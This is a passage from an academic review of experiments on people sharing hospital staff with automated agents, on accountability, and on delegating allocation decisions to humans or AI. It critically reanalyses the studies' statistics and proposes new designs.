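- The uncooperative agent asked whenever it needed someone, whether or not the player had anyone to send. Its rates for granting requests were 50, 25 and 0 per cent.

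In the first experiment, players had their quiet period before their busy one. They granted an average of 35.8 per cent of the cooperative agent's requests and 23 per cent of the uncooperative agent's. The cooperative agent granted 54 per cent of players' requests, and the uncooperative agent granted 28 per cent. These figures exclude requests for staff that the other side did not have. Players made more requests to the uncooperative agent, and they did not exploit the cooperative one by taking its staff and refusing to give any back. Players and agents together treated slightly more patients when the agent was cooperative.

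Players may have been returning a favour, but they may also have found the cooperative agent's requests easier to grant. That agent asked only when the player had staff to spare, while the uncooperative agent asked so often that players had many more requests to refuse. Excluding requests that players could not have met solves only part of this problem, because a player with one free nurse and a patient on the way still has a good reason to refuse. Chiou acknowledges that her experiments cannot separate a social response to the agent from cooperation that the task produced.

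The second experiment put the busy period first, and players were slow to ask for help. Their requests peaked at the end of the busy period, just as the agent was about to need its own staff, whereas in the first experiment they had peaked halfway through. Chiou's explanation is that players concentrated on their own rooms and forgot they could get help, a narrowing of attention under heavy load known as cognitive tunnelling. Players still granted the agent's requests. Joint totals were again lower with the uncooperative agent. If nurses are also slow to ask for help, a scheduling program that sends staff only on request will leave some of the busiest wards short.

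### Giving without being asked

Chiou next removed requests. She expected players to see staff they hadn't asked for as a stronger sign of goodwill, and to have more attention left for the agent's needs if they didn't have to ask. Fifty people played two games each, with the busy period first. Half had a cooperative agent, which waited until the player ran out of one type of staff and then sent that type if it had any spare. The other half had an uncooperative agent, which also waited until the player ran out of a type but then sent spare staff at random. The agents gave staff at the same rates at which they had granted requests in the earlier experiments.

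Neither the number of staff that players gave away nor the joint total differed significantly between the two groups, but the timing did. Players with the cooperative agent gave away fewer staff than those with the uncooperative agent during their own busy period, when they should have been keeping them, and more during their quiet period, when the agent needed help.

Chiou measured reciprocity as the number of staff the player gave minus the number the agent gave, divided by the number the agent gave. A player who received 20 staff and gave 23 would score 15 per cent. Players gave the cooperative agent 5 to 6 per cent more staff than it gave them, but the uncooperative agent 13 to 18 per cent more.

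Players did not necessarily feel more generous towards the uncooperative agent, because the measure also counts returning unneeded staff as reciprocity. For example, if a surgeon arrives when the player needs a nurse, the player may send the surgeon back. Players also triggered some of these unhelpful gifts themselves, often by putting a patient in a room with only one of the two staff members needed, which used up their spare staff and made the agent send more. The measure was also a poor guide in the first request experiment. Players gave the cooperative agent about 19 per cent less than they had received and the uncooperative agent about 10 per cent more, yet more patients got treatment with the cooperative agent.

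Chiou compared asking with giving using the first two games of the request experiment that also began with a busy period. The average joint total was 32.61 patients with requests and 35.97 with free giving, about 10 per cent more. Her statistical test treated each person's two games as if different people had played them, which overstates its precision, but the gap is probably too large to be chance.

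The reason for the gap is much less certain. The giving version had a redesigned screen and an agent whose built-in delays were half as long, so the agent could treat patients faster regardless of how staff moved. Chiou also replaced two players who had given the agent nothing, which probably raised the average. She accepts that the change in how staff moved may not account for the whole improvement. Chiou, Lee and Su (2019) returned to the comparison in *Negotiated and reciprocal exchange structures in human-agent cooperation*.

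The experiments also do not establish that sharing was better than not sharing, because no group played without it. Chiou calculated that a fast, flawless scheduler who never shared could treat 21 patients in the hospital that was busy first and 16 in the other, or 37 in total. The average with free giving was slightly lower. Real players were slower and made mistakes, so sharing may still have helped them.

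She advises designers to consider combining the two arrangements, so that people and agents can both request and offer staff. Participants' comments support this. One person in the giving experiment called it a burden to deal with "someone else when you can't communicate with them."

### Responsiveness as well as reliability

Chiou and Lee (2021) argue in *Trusting Automation* that research on calibrating trust, the main concern of Lee and See, neglects the relationship between a person and an increasingly capable agent, and outcomes such as cooperation that depend on both. They think designers should support a continuing process in which people and automation can influence each other, rather than maximise trust or merely calibrate it. An agent's responsiveness ("responsivity") and its ability to resolve conflicting goals may then matter more for design than its reliability.

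A staffing program could be reliable without being responsive. It might correctly forecast how many nurses each ward will need every night, yet do nothing when a ward calls for help after two patients collapse at the same time. A charge nurse could trust its forecasts and still be reluctant to lend it a nurse.

Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee (who is not John Lee) define responsivity in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* as the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. They propose five working criteria. The machine should

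- have the resources to do its task, and say so in good time if it does not,
- anticipate the needs of the person it works with, and notice when that person misses a signal,
- make clear who is doing what, and take the initiative when that is appropriate,
- keep track of changes in its surroundings, and
- put shared goals first, even when they conflict with that person's own goals.

The second and fifth criteria can conflict. A program that denies one ward's request for a nurse because another ward needs the nurse more serves the shared goal, but the charge nurse who asked may see only a refusal. Chiou and Jessica Lee were still developing an instrument to measure responsivity when they wrote. Until one exists, it will be hard to test whether responsivity predicts trust better than reliability does.

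The microworld experiments give the argument some support. Players shared staff differently with the cooperative and uncooperative agents, which differed in how they shared but treated patients equally well, so reliability alone would not explain the players' behaviour. In the giving experiment, however, players generally did not recognise that the cooperative agent was more responsive, sending the type of staff they lacked. Part of that responsiveness was holding back staff that players couldn't use, which is easy to miss. An agent is unlikely to earn trust for responsiveness that people don't notice, so a staffing program may need to explain why it has held a nurse back.

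Chiou treats lending staff as a sign of trust because it makes the lender vulnerable, but players could lend for other reasons. They were told to treat as many patients as possible, and after each game they saw a chart of the patients treated in both hospitals. They could also lend staff simply because they did not need them. Refusing to lend did not necessarily show distrust either. The two players whom Chiou replaced both scored at least four out of six on a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust, and both understood that the hospitals depended on each other. One of them explained, "I was going so fast I forgot the other agent." Among the other 50 players, questionnaire scores did not explain a significant part of the differences in behaviour. However, the questionnaire asked about trust in people, and Chiou did not report a direct measure of trust in the agent.

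The players were mostly young adults from around a university, who were paid ten dollars for about an hour. Nurses who redeploy staff every day might ask for help sooner, and Chiou suggests that experience could reduce the tunnelling. The agents were also much simpler than current ones. They followed fixed rates and could not explain a refusal or promise to return a nurse. In *Experimental Exploration*, Jiang, Wang and Hui (2025) studied how 30 people cooperated with agents built on large language models, some of which they presented as a human or as a rule-based program. People might more easily notice that an agent is being considerate if it can converse, but they might also trust it because its explanations are persuasive, even if it shares no better.

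Patients in the game do not get worse while they wait, and a hospital that turns one away loses only the chance of a point. All nurses are interchangeable, whereas a real ward may not be able to use a nurse without the right training. Wilkins notes that the game is not meant to depict real hospital scheduling, and that its design lets people without expertise play it. Players may have lent staff more freely than a charge nurse would, because a bad loan hurt nobody, or less freely, because no patient suffered when they refused.

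## Expecting an interview: accountability in the hospital simulation

Chiou's experiments varied how the agent behaved. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) reports a later experiment with a version of the same microworld. All 40 players were asked to share resources with an automated agent that behaved the same way for everyone, but half expected to have to justify their strategy afterwards. This experiment is more directly relevant to hospital allocation than the flight simulations are, because players divided scarce staff between two sets of patients. But the players were students in a game, and the agent never advised them on whom to treat.

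Wilkins's thesis, which Chiou supervised, gives a fuller account. The thesis and the article almost certainly describe the same 40 people, so the article is not a replication. Wilkins is an author of both, and they match in the task, the two conditions, the number of people and the direction of every result they share. The article's main addition is an analysis of decision time, which is not in the thesis.

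### One line on a training slide

Wilkins recruited 41 people aged 18 to 30, who took part for course credit and learned the game by reading slides on their own. The accountable group saw an extra line on one slide saying that a subject-matter expert would interview them at the end about their strategies. The comparison group didn't see this line. Wilkins told them that a hard-drive fault had stopped data collection, and left an unplugged drive next to the computer to make the story believable, but the computer still recorded everyone's game.

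After two short practice games, everyone played the main game and filled in questionnaires. Wilkins excluded one player from the accountable group because the agent's score was not recorded, which left 20 people in each group.

Wilkins posed as an assistant who knew little about the study, so that no one in the room would seem to be an authority during the game. Accountable players still expected to meet an expert later. The expected interview met most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for careful thinking, since these players learned of it before they started, did not know the expert's views and expected questions about their method.

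The procedure in the thesis ends with the questionnaires and a thank-you, without an interview. Telling people to expect an interview that never happens works once, but nurses who were told this every month would soon stop preparing.

### More sharing, but no clear gain overall

Accountable players gave the agent about 50 per cent more staff than the comparison group did. The agent's hospital treated more patients and the players' own hospitals treated fewer. The table gives Wilkins's averages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Each interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if accountability had no effect.

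| Outcome | Accountable group | Comparison group | Difference (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff given to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 | +4.65 (1.8 to 7.5) | 0.002 |
| Patients the player treated | 79.6 | 82.6 | −3.0 (−4.9 to −1.1) | 0.003 |
| Patients the agent treated | 57.95 | 53.2 | +4.75 (1.1 to 8.4) | 0.012 |
| Joint total | 137.55 | 135.8 | +1.75 (−1.9 to 5.4) | 0.337 |

For each extra staff member that accountable players gave the agent, it treated about one more patient and the player treated about 0.65 fewer. That would be a modest net gain, but the joint totals vary too much to establish it. The interval for the difference in totals runs from a loss of about two patients to a gain of more than five, so the experiment also did not show that accountability leaves the total unchanged. With 20 people per group, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference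 only if that difference was about five patients or more. Detecting a difference of 1.75 patients with the same probability would take nearly 170 people per group.

Accountability had a clearer effect on how treatment was split between the hospitals. The player's hospital treated 29.4 more patients than the agent's in the comparison group, but only 21.7 more in the accountable group. A regional manager who wants neither hospital to fall far behind might welcome the smaller gap, but a manager who sees only the player's own results would see a decline and might criticise the player for it.

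Wilkins had predicted that accountable players would score higher on every measure, including their own patients, and afterwards interpreted their lower scores as a willingness to put the agent's needs first. Wilkins also suggested that they may have played more slowly, but did not measure speed. León and colleagues later reported that accountable players did take longer to make decisions. A slow player treats fewer patients even without lending anyone, so slower play, rather than generosity, may explain some of the three lost patients.

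The comparison group's scores also varied unusually little, with a standard deviation of 1.57 patients against 3.84 in the accountable group. Perhaps these players were already treating nearly everyone who arrived. If so, accountability could have lowered scores much more than it could have raised them.

### Feeling prepared and feeling busy

Wilkins found no established measure of accountability, so created one for the thesis. After the game, players rated from one to seven how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer. The accountable group averaged 5.55 and the comparison group 5.95. This difference is in the opposite direction from the prediction and could easily be due to chance.

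The question probably measures confidence more than accountability. As Wilkins suggests, people in the comparison group may have felt well prepared because they thought no record existed to contradict them, while the prospect of a real interview may have made the others less sure. Asking players how likely they were to be questioned would have been a better check. Without that, the only evidence that the slide made players feel accountable is that they behaved differently.

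Players also rated their workload on the six scales of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Wilkins expected accountable players to give higher ratings on all six. They rated mental demand (3.85 against 3.75 on a scale from 0 to 7) and frustration slightly higher, and physical demand, time pressure, effort and their own performance slightly lower, but none of these differences was significant.

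### Correcting for eleven outcomes

Wilkins tested eleven outcomes: the four in the table, preparedness and the six workload ratings. If accountability affected none of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43 per cent. A Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 ÷ 11 = 0.0045.

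After correction for multiple comparisons, accountable players still gave away significantly more staff (p = 0.002) and treated significantly fewer of their own patients (p = 0.003). The increase in the agent's patients (p = 0.012) is not significant after correction, and the other eight results were not significant even before it. Counting decision time as a twelfth outcome lowers the threshold to 0.0042, but the same two results remain significant.

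The correction is strict here because the outcomes overlap. The joint total, for example, is the sum of the two hospitals' scores. Wilkins made predictions about all eleven outcomes, so eleven is the more natural number to correct for. Correcting only for the four outcomes from the game would give a threshold of 0.0125, which the agent's gain would just pass. The evidence that accountable players gave more and treated fewer of their own patients is therefore firmer than the evidence that their generosity helped the other hospital.

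The sample was small, which no correction can make up for, and small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate effects. The interval for sharing runs from about two extra staff members to more than seven. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. In a related joint task, accountable people also cooperated more with an automated agent and processed fewer units themselves, but in that task they reported more frustration as well.

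### Sharing is not calibrated reliance

The experiment did not measure calibrated reliance, because the agent gave no advice. Players could lend a nurse at a good or a bad moment, but the number of staff they lent does not show whether the timing was good.

The questionnaires also had no question about whether players trusted the agent, and the results give another reason to doubt Chiou's reading of lending as a sign of trust. The extra line on the slide contained no information about the agent, yet players who read it lent more. Some of them may have come to trust the agent during the game as it returned their favours. Others may have lent it staff without particularly trusting it, because they expected to be interviewed soon.

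### Why an interview might increase sharing

Accountable players may have thought harder about both hospitals. Their longer decision times fit this explanation, and so does a lot of earlier research. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, which reviewed 266 experiments, found that accountability had many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave. Accountable Governance, a research site at Utrecht University, summarises an experiment in which professional regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability affected how long the regulators took, improved their recall and countered recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the latest information.

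The joint total in the hospital game did not clearly rise, though it should have if players had thought harder about where staff were needed. Players also did not report more mental demand. They could have spent the extra time hesitating or sharing staff, since each gift in Chiou's giving version required them to choose a type of staff and then confirm the choice.

Chiou's measure of useful gifts could help settle this. She counted a gift as useful if the receiver used that staff member in its next complete assignment of staff to a patient. In their quiet period, her own players gave the cooperative agent plenty of staff, but it could not use many of them straight away. If accountable players were thinking more carefully, a larger share of their gifts should have been useful. If they only gave more, that share should have stayed the same or fallen.

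Giving more without choosing better is what one would expect from players who wanted to look cooperative. It is easier to tell an expert "I tried to help the other hospital" than "I kept all my nurses." Wilkins took care not to hint at how accountable players should behave, and argues that their actions therefore came from accountability, not priming. But the game had a button for giving staff away, and the other hospital's waiting room started out more crowded than the player's, so students could easily have guessed that the expert would ask about sharing staff.

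Impression management can also make people use automation less. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people who wrote code with both a human partner and an AI submitted a smaller share of AI-generated code than people who worked with the AI alone. They felt most accountable when both partners could see each other's prompts and the AI's replies. One participant did not want another person to look down on them for relying on AI. Another, whose transcript showed little conversation with the partner, kept using the AI out of habit. Relying on an AI may look lazy to a fellow programmer. The same motive could therefore reduce people's use of AI in programming but make them more generous to an automated agent in the hospital simulation, where lending a nurse to a crowded hospital looks considerate.

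The number of staff given also varied less in the accountable group (standard deviation 3.46) than in the comparison group (5.33), which offers a little more support. Players might converge like this if they were aiming for an amount they could defend, although the difference could still be due to chance.

Accountable people may also hand things over to avoid blame. *The buck stops there* reports an experiment on delegating travel arrangements to a software agent. The more accountable people felt, the more they intended to delegate, which the researchers had not expected. They suggested that participants saw delegation as a way to shift blame. This explanation fits the hospital game less well, because a player who gives away a nurse gains an excuse for a low score but still has the same patients waiting.

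### Being recorded

All of these explanations assume that the interview made the difference, but the comparison group also believed that nobody was recording their game. Accountable players may have shared more because they thought there would be a record. Or they may have played as people normally do in an experiment, while the comparison group shared less than usual because the session no longer seemed to count.

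The comparison group treated more of their own patients than the accountable group did, so they were still trying. Wilkins suggests that calling the task a game and showing the scores may have motivated everyone. But with no data at stake, the natural way to enjoy a game with a visible score is to raise your own score.

Hospital computer systems already record many of the decisions staff make, so a hospital considering interviewing nurses about their bed decisions needs to know how much difference interviews would make beyond recording. The experiment does not show this, because it compared people who expected to be both recorded and interviewed with people who expected neither.

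### An agent that returns favours

The agent may have made the effect of the interview look larger than it was. It shared in much the same way as the player, so a player who gave slightly more staff also received slightly more, and then had more to give. Chiou saw a similar feedback loop in her own giving experiment.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a player gives *a* staff members unprompted, and also sends back a fraction *r* of those who arrive from the agent. If the agent matches the player's gifts one for one, the player's total, *G*, is

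*G* = *a* + *rG*, so *G* = *a* ÷ (1 − *r*).

A player who sends back half of the staff they receive gives twice as many in total as they give unprompted. The 4.65 extra gifts in the accountable group would then come from only about 2.3 unprompted ones. If players sent back three quarters, about 1.2 would be enough. These fractions are invented, and the true multiplier is unknown because Wilkins does not report how many staff the agent gave.

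Amplification could enlarge a difference between the groups, but it would not create one. If the agent multiplied everyone's gifts by the same factor, the spread within each group would grow in proportion to the gap between them, and the statistical test would give the same result. The same interview might produce a much smaller response with a scheduling program that lent nurses by a fixed rule, regardless of what a ward had given.

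### A design that would separate the explanations

A new experiment could give everyone the same goal, to treat as many patients as possible across both hospitals, and vary what players believe will happen afterwards:

- Nobody will keep a record of the game.
- The computer will record the game, but nobody will ask about it.
- The computer will record the game, and an expert with unknown priorities will interview the player.
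- The computer will record the game, and an expert known to care most about the player's own hospital will interview the player.
- The computer will record the game, and an expert known to care most about the joint total will interview the player.

Half the players in each condition would have an agent that returns favours, and the other half an agent that shares at a fixed rate. The researchers would record how many staff the players gave away and how many of those gifts raised the joint total. They could tell whether a gift raised the total by replaying the game without it.

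| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Careful thought | A larger share of gifts raises the joint total, whichever expert the player expects |
| Looking cooperative | Sharing falls when the expert cares about the player's own hospital, and rises when the expert cares about the joint total |
| Being recorded | Recording alone increases sharing, and an interview adds little |
| Reciprocity | The interview has a smaller effect on sharing when the agent shares at a fixed rate |

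Several explanations could turn out to be partly true. The design would still be useful, because it would show how much each contributes.

An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two of the five conditions would require about 64 people in each, or 320 for all five. Testing whether the agent's reciprocity changes the effect of the interview would require about four times as many people as a simple comparison to detect an effect of the same size.

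The interview could also cover different subjects. Wilkins's players expected to justify their strategies, which is process accountability. *Knowledge Sharing*, a conference paper about employees, proposes that people with high output may share what they know with colleagues more willingly under outcome accountability, because they feel more confident about their performance. In the hospital game, some players could expect questions only about their final score, which would be outcome accountability. Wilkins also asks whether accountability can focus people's effort on a chosen part of a complicated job. An interview that covered only the timing of loans would test this.

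Players could then return for a second session, some after a real interview and others after learning there would be none. Wilkins's session lasted about 45 minutes, and according to the thesis, nobody knows how long such effects last. A second session would show whether the effect of expecting an interview fades faster when no interview takes place.

To measure calibrated reliance, the researchers would also need the agent to give advice. The game could occasionally pause and ask whether the player wanted to lend someone, before and after showing the agent's recommendation. As in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, the recommendations could be more reliable for some players than for others. Because the researchers would know which patients were about to arrive, they could calculate whether each loan would raise the joint total, and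 so whether the advice was right. If accountability improved players' judgement, they would accept more of the good recommendations while rejecting at least as many of the bad ones. If it only made them more generous, they would accept more recommendations to lend, both good and bad.

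## Choosing which patients to treat, and when people hand the choice over

Players in the hospital game lent staff to an automated agent, but they never had to weigh one patient's needs against another's. Jessica Lee gave people that task in her master's thesis, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators* (2024), which Chiou supervised. They chose patients for a clinic, then either kept their own list or adopted one from a human or automated collaborator. Lee did not vary accountability, so her experiment shows when people hand over an allocation decision, but not whether being accountable for it would change what they do.

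### Thirteen patients out of twenty

The 132 participants, recruited mainly from a large American university, joined a video call and imagined being a primary care physician who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had three scores from 1 to 5, for the severity of their condition, the profit from treating them, and the "relationship" that time with them would build. Lee gave participants two goals. They should get as many points as possible, and their relationship points should exceed their profit points by at least 10. She presented the second goal as a new guideline from the physicians' union. Each point short of 10 cost the clinic a tenth of its clients, and cost the participant a tenth of the score:

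final score = total points × (relationship points − profit points) ÷ 10,

where the multiplier cannot rise above 1 or fall below 0. A list with 150 points and a gap of 9 would score 150 × 0.9 = 135.

Once participants had settled on a list, Lee told them that a collaborator had chosen 13 patients from the same 20. The collaborator was fictional. Participants read a short description of it as either a person or automation, including how it usually weighed profit against relationship. They saw the points its list would earn, but not which patients were on it. They could take the whole list, which Lee calls delegation, or none of it.

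Collaborators with aligned goals offered the best possible list, worth 153 points. Those with misaligned goals offered a list worth the same total, but it broke the guideline by favouring the wrong kind of points.

| Collaborator | Participants who delegated | Own list was already the best | Final list was the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, aligned goals | 24 | 6 | 26 |
| Automation, aligned goals | 15 | 4 | 18 |
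| Human, misaligned goals | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Automation, misaligned goals | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the four groups were equal in size, each had 33 people, so 73 per cent delegated to the aligned human and 45 per cent to the aligned automation. Everyone who adopted an aligned list automatically ended up with the best list. Results were therefore better with the aligned human because more people delegated, not because the advice was different.

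Because participants made their own list first, the counts also roughly measure underreliance. With aligned automation, 29 people had a worse list than the one offered, and 14 of them (48 per cent) switched. With the aligned human, 20 out of 27 did (74 per cent).

### Why nobody delegated when goals differed

Lee concludes that shared goals are crucial to delegation. However, participants had a simpler reason to refuse a misaligned list, because they could see that it broke the guideline. They could check this with one subtraction, and a list with at least as many profit points as relationship points would score nothing. Participants could reject such a list without having any opinion about the collaborator's goals. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a collaborator who had different goals but still produced a good list.

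A charge nurse rarely gets such a clear warning. If a hospital bought a program to shorten stays, the program's ranking of patients might look much like the ranking from one designed to save lives, and the nurse couldn't tell the difference from the totals on the screen.

The small groups also limit what can be concluded from the counts. Although none of the 66 delegated, the true delegation rate could be as high as about 5 per cent. Lee's test compared only the 24 people who delegated to a human with the 15 who delegated to an automated collaborator, leaving out everyone who refused, and found no significant difference (p = 0.150). Including the refusals in a standard test on the two aligned groups gives a p-value of about 0.02, or 0.045 with a correction for small samples. The preference for the human may therefore be real, but the 95 per cent interval for its size runs from about 4 to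 50 percentage points.

Some of the preference for human collaborators had little to do with the quality of the list. Ten participants had already found the best list themselves, so the aligned collaborator's totals were identical to theirs. Four of the six with a human collaborator still adopted the collaborator's list, compared with one of the four with automation. In interviews, some participants said they had delegated because the human had more expertise, while others said they wanted to protect the person's feelings or help their career. Participants also expected to be able to discuss the reasoning with a human, but rarely thought they could do so with automation.

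The point system is another problem, because many participants did not accept it. Forty-two adopted their own goals, and 38 of these put severity first. All 38 kept their own lists, which scored about 146 on average. Under Lee's rules, a very sick patient with 5 points for severity and 1 each for relationship and profit adds 7 to the total, while a mildly ill patient with 1, 5 and 3 adds 9. Choosing the sicker patient therefore lowers the score. The "aligned" collaborator shared the experimenter's goals, so participants who rejected its list because they put severity first would appear to be under-relying on good advice. Several participants said that severity should always come first in health care, and many clinicians would agree.

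### Delegating to avoid a hard choice

Lee's participants could delegate only after they had done the work of choosing, whereas Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, let people delegate before they had to choose. Their two main experiments, run from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, had 5,639 participants.

Participants chose between two real donations. If they did nothing, five dollars would go to the Against Malaria Foundation for a mosquito net for one child. They could instead have seven dollars go to Helen Keller International for vitamin A for seven children. Depending on their group, they could also delegate the choice to an AI or to another participant drawn at random. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity got the money. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

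| Participants | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to another participant |
|---|---|---|
| 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| About 4,840 people in Germany and the US | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Those in the German and US samples with a real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Those in the German and US samples with a hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Most people kept the decision, but participants were consistently more willing to give it to an AI than to another person. They may have wanted to spare the other person a burden. To test this, Hüholt and Szech ran a follow-up with 592 Americans, stressing to one group that the other participant had already decided and would not have to do anything more. The share who delegated to a person was about the same with this reassurance (11.6 per cent) as without it (11 per cent), while 18.6 per cent delegated to the AI.

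Real stakes made people more likely to delegate to an AI and less likely to delegate to a person. The odds of delegating to an AI were about 17 per cent lower when the donation was hypothetical than when it was real. The paper describes delegation to AI as 40 per cent less likely in the hypothetical case, but that figure compares the effect of the stakes on delegation to an AI with their effect on delegation to a person.

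Participants also rated AI's ability to make moral decisions on a five-point scale. Among those who could delegate to an AI, the average was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.17). Among those who could delegate only to a person, the average was 2.47 whether the donation was real or hypothetical. Since the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, earlier opinions about AI are unlikely to explain the pattern. Hüholt and Szech argue that people who wanted to escape a real decision raised their opinion of AI to justify delegating to it.

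The effect is small, and even the higher average is below the middle of the scale. People gave their ratings after deciding, so they could have used a higher opinion of AI to talk themselves into delegating or to excuse it afterwards. The hypothetical version also differed in that people who declined to delegate never had to pick a charity.

The students' stated reasons allow a more innocent reading. About the same number said they wanted to hand over responsibility whether the delegate was an AI (13 of 68 delegators) or a person (12 of 27). Many more expected a better decision from the AI (30) than from a person (one). They may have sincerely believed this, but nobody had told them anything about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.

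In both Karlsruhe experiments people preferred to delegate to the AI, while Lee's participants seem to have preferred the human. This could be because the human in Lee's study was a colleague with relevant experience, while the one in Karlsruhe was a stranger with no better claim to decide than the participant. Lee's participants could also compare scores, whereas the donation had no agreed right answer. A nurse might therefore prefer a senior colleague's view to a program's, but prefer the program's view to that of a nurse from another ward who knows no more about the patients.

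### Whether delegation removes responsibility

On a five-point scale, people who delegated to another participant rated their own responsibility about 0.76 points lower than people who decided for themselves. Those who delegated to an AI rated theirs a further 0.24 points lower. Delegating may have made people feel less responsible, or people who wanted less responsibility may have been more likely to delegate.

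Other people may not see responsibility the same way. In experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people judging a human and an AI who shared moral responsibility put more of it on the human. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), 633 people divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser whose advice the decision-maker had followed. When the advice was selfish, a human adviser scored 37.8 and an AI adviser 35.7, and the gap was similar when the advice was generous. AI advice therefore relieved the decision-maker of slightly less responsibility than human advice did, though the difference is too small to matter much in a single case. However, Hüholt and Szech cite an earlier experiment in which people punished a decision-maker less for a bad outcome when the decision-maker had delegated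 to a machine rather than to a person.

In *Don't blame me* (2026), changing which actions people could select when overseeing a system significantly changed how morally responsible they thought the overseer was, but did not significantly change how responsible they thought the developer was. A hospital that limits what a nurse can do on the screen may therefore change how people judge the nurse without changing how they judge the company that designed the screen.

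A nurse who follows a ranking to escape responsibility may therefore feel relieved right away but still be blamed if somebody later looks into the decision.

### People who habitually pass the buck

Some people are more inclined than others to leave decisions to someone else. Psychologists call this tendency "buckpassing" and measure it by asking people whether statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me" are true of them. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the tendency extends to AI.

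The 810 volunteers each judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. They imagined that a manager had asked them to prepare a leaflet for a children's health organisation. For each statement, they could answer at once, or click to see ChatGPT's verdict and then click again for an explanation. The verdict was wrong for four of the ten, and the instructions warned that the AI could make mistakes.

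People who scored high on buckpassing looked at the verdict for 33 per cent of statements, compared with 25 per cent for low scorers. Each extra point on the 12-point buckpassing scale was associated with spending 0.4 seconds less on an explanation (the average was about 14 seconds) and with 9 per cent higher odds of reporting more reliance on the AI. People who scored high on vigilance, a tendency to gather information carefully before deciding, spent longer on the explanations.

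These correlations are weak. The link between buckpassing and looking at the verdict was no longer clearly significant once Mei and colleagues adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI (p = 0.06). High buckpassers were also about as accurate as low scorers (68 per cent against 71 per cent). A hospital would gain little by screening its staff for buckpassing.

When the AI's verdict was wrong, participants who had looked at it answered correctly 23 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for those who had not. When the verdict was right, those who had looked were correct 90 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for those who had not. People probably looked when they were unsure, so seeing the wrong verdict did not necessarily cause the whole drop in accuracy. Still, many participants followed wrong advice even with a manager in mind and a warning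 on the screen. The manager was imaginary and the same for everyone, so the experiment does not show whether expecting real questions would have helped.

### What people want when they are the patient

In *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) asked 478 North Americans to imagine being patients in short scenarios. In some, a health professional or an AI app decided whether they would get a kidney or a ventilator. The table gives the average ratings for those allocation scenarios.

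| Rating | Human grants | AI grants | Human refuses | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated with dignity and respect (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.37 | 3.06 | 2.80 |
| Treated as less than human (1–5) | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.01 | 3.52 |
| Trust in the decision-maker (1–5) | 3.63 | 3.14 | 3.23 | 2.70 |
| Appropriate decision-maker (1–7) | 4.92 | 4.28 | 4.61 | 3.66 |

Formosa and colleagues conclude that, for feeling respected, the outcome of an allocation decision matters more than who makes it. The first row supports this. Getting the kidney or ventilator raised the rating by about half a point, while having a human decide raised it by only about a quarter of a point or less, which was not significant. The other rows differ, because who decided had a larger effect than the outcome on whether people felt dehumanised and whether they thought the decision-maker appropriate, and at least as large an effect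 on trust.

The scenarios gave people no information about which decision-maker performed better. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024) provided that information in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* They first asked 50 British residents what makes for good triage, then surveyed 800 people about hospital staff and autonomous programs. People thought staff were better at thinking, communicating and feeling, and programs were better at avoiding bias and mistakes. In three further studies, with 371, 181 and 378 people, good performance by the program was enough to shift people's preference from staff to the program, especially when the program did better on the qualities people already associated with it.

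Rolison and colleagues cite earlier research that found more persistent resistance. People preferred a physician's assessment even when told that a computer's was better, partly because they thought a computer would overlook what was unusual about them. People may be readier to accept a program when thinking about how to queue patients fairly than when thinking about their own case. Even if a hospital publishes its program's accuracy, a patient ranked low may still want to know whether anyone looked at their chart.

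Both sets of studies compare a human to a program acting alone, so they do not show how patients would judge the more common arrangement, in which a nurse decides after seeing a program's ranking.

### Checking the agent or letting it decide

People who have to answer for a choice could check an agent's advice more closely, as they seem to have done in the flight simulator. They could instead use the agent as an excuse, as the experiment on travel arrangements suggested. None of the studies in this section varied accountability, but their designs have features that would probably push people toward either checking the advice or hiding behind it.

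| Study | Features that favour checking or keeping the choice | Features that favour handing it over |
|---|---|---|
| Lee | People make their own list first, can compare scores, and lose points for breaking the guideline | The collaborator has relevant experience, and people do not see which patients they would be refusing |
| Hüholt and Szech | A real donation makes people less willing to leave the choice to a stranger | People can delegate before choosing, have no right answer to check against, and never learn the outcome |
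| Mei and colleagues | A warning says that the AI can be wrong, and an explanation is available | The verdict is one click away, and mistakes cost nothing |

Bed allocation has features of both the patient-selection task and the donation task. The nurse can read the charts, but usually does not learn whether the decision was right. If the ranking appears before the nurse has formed a view, and nobody will ask about a patient the program ranked low, accepting the ranking is an easy way to avoid an unpleasant choice. A hospital could ask the nurse to record a first choice before seeing the ranking, which would bring the task closer to Lee's. Hüholt and Szech suggest researching whether it helps to trace outcomes back to the person who delegated. On a ward, this could mean telling the nurse what happened to the patient who did not get the bed.

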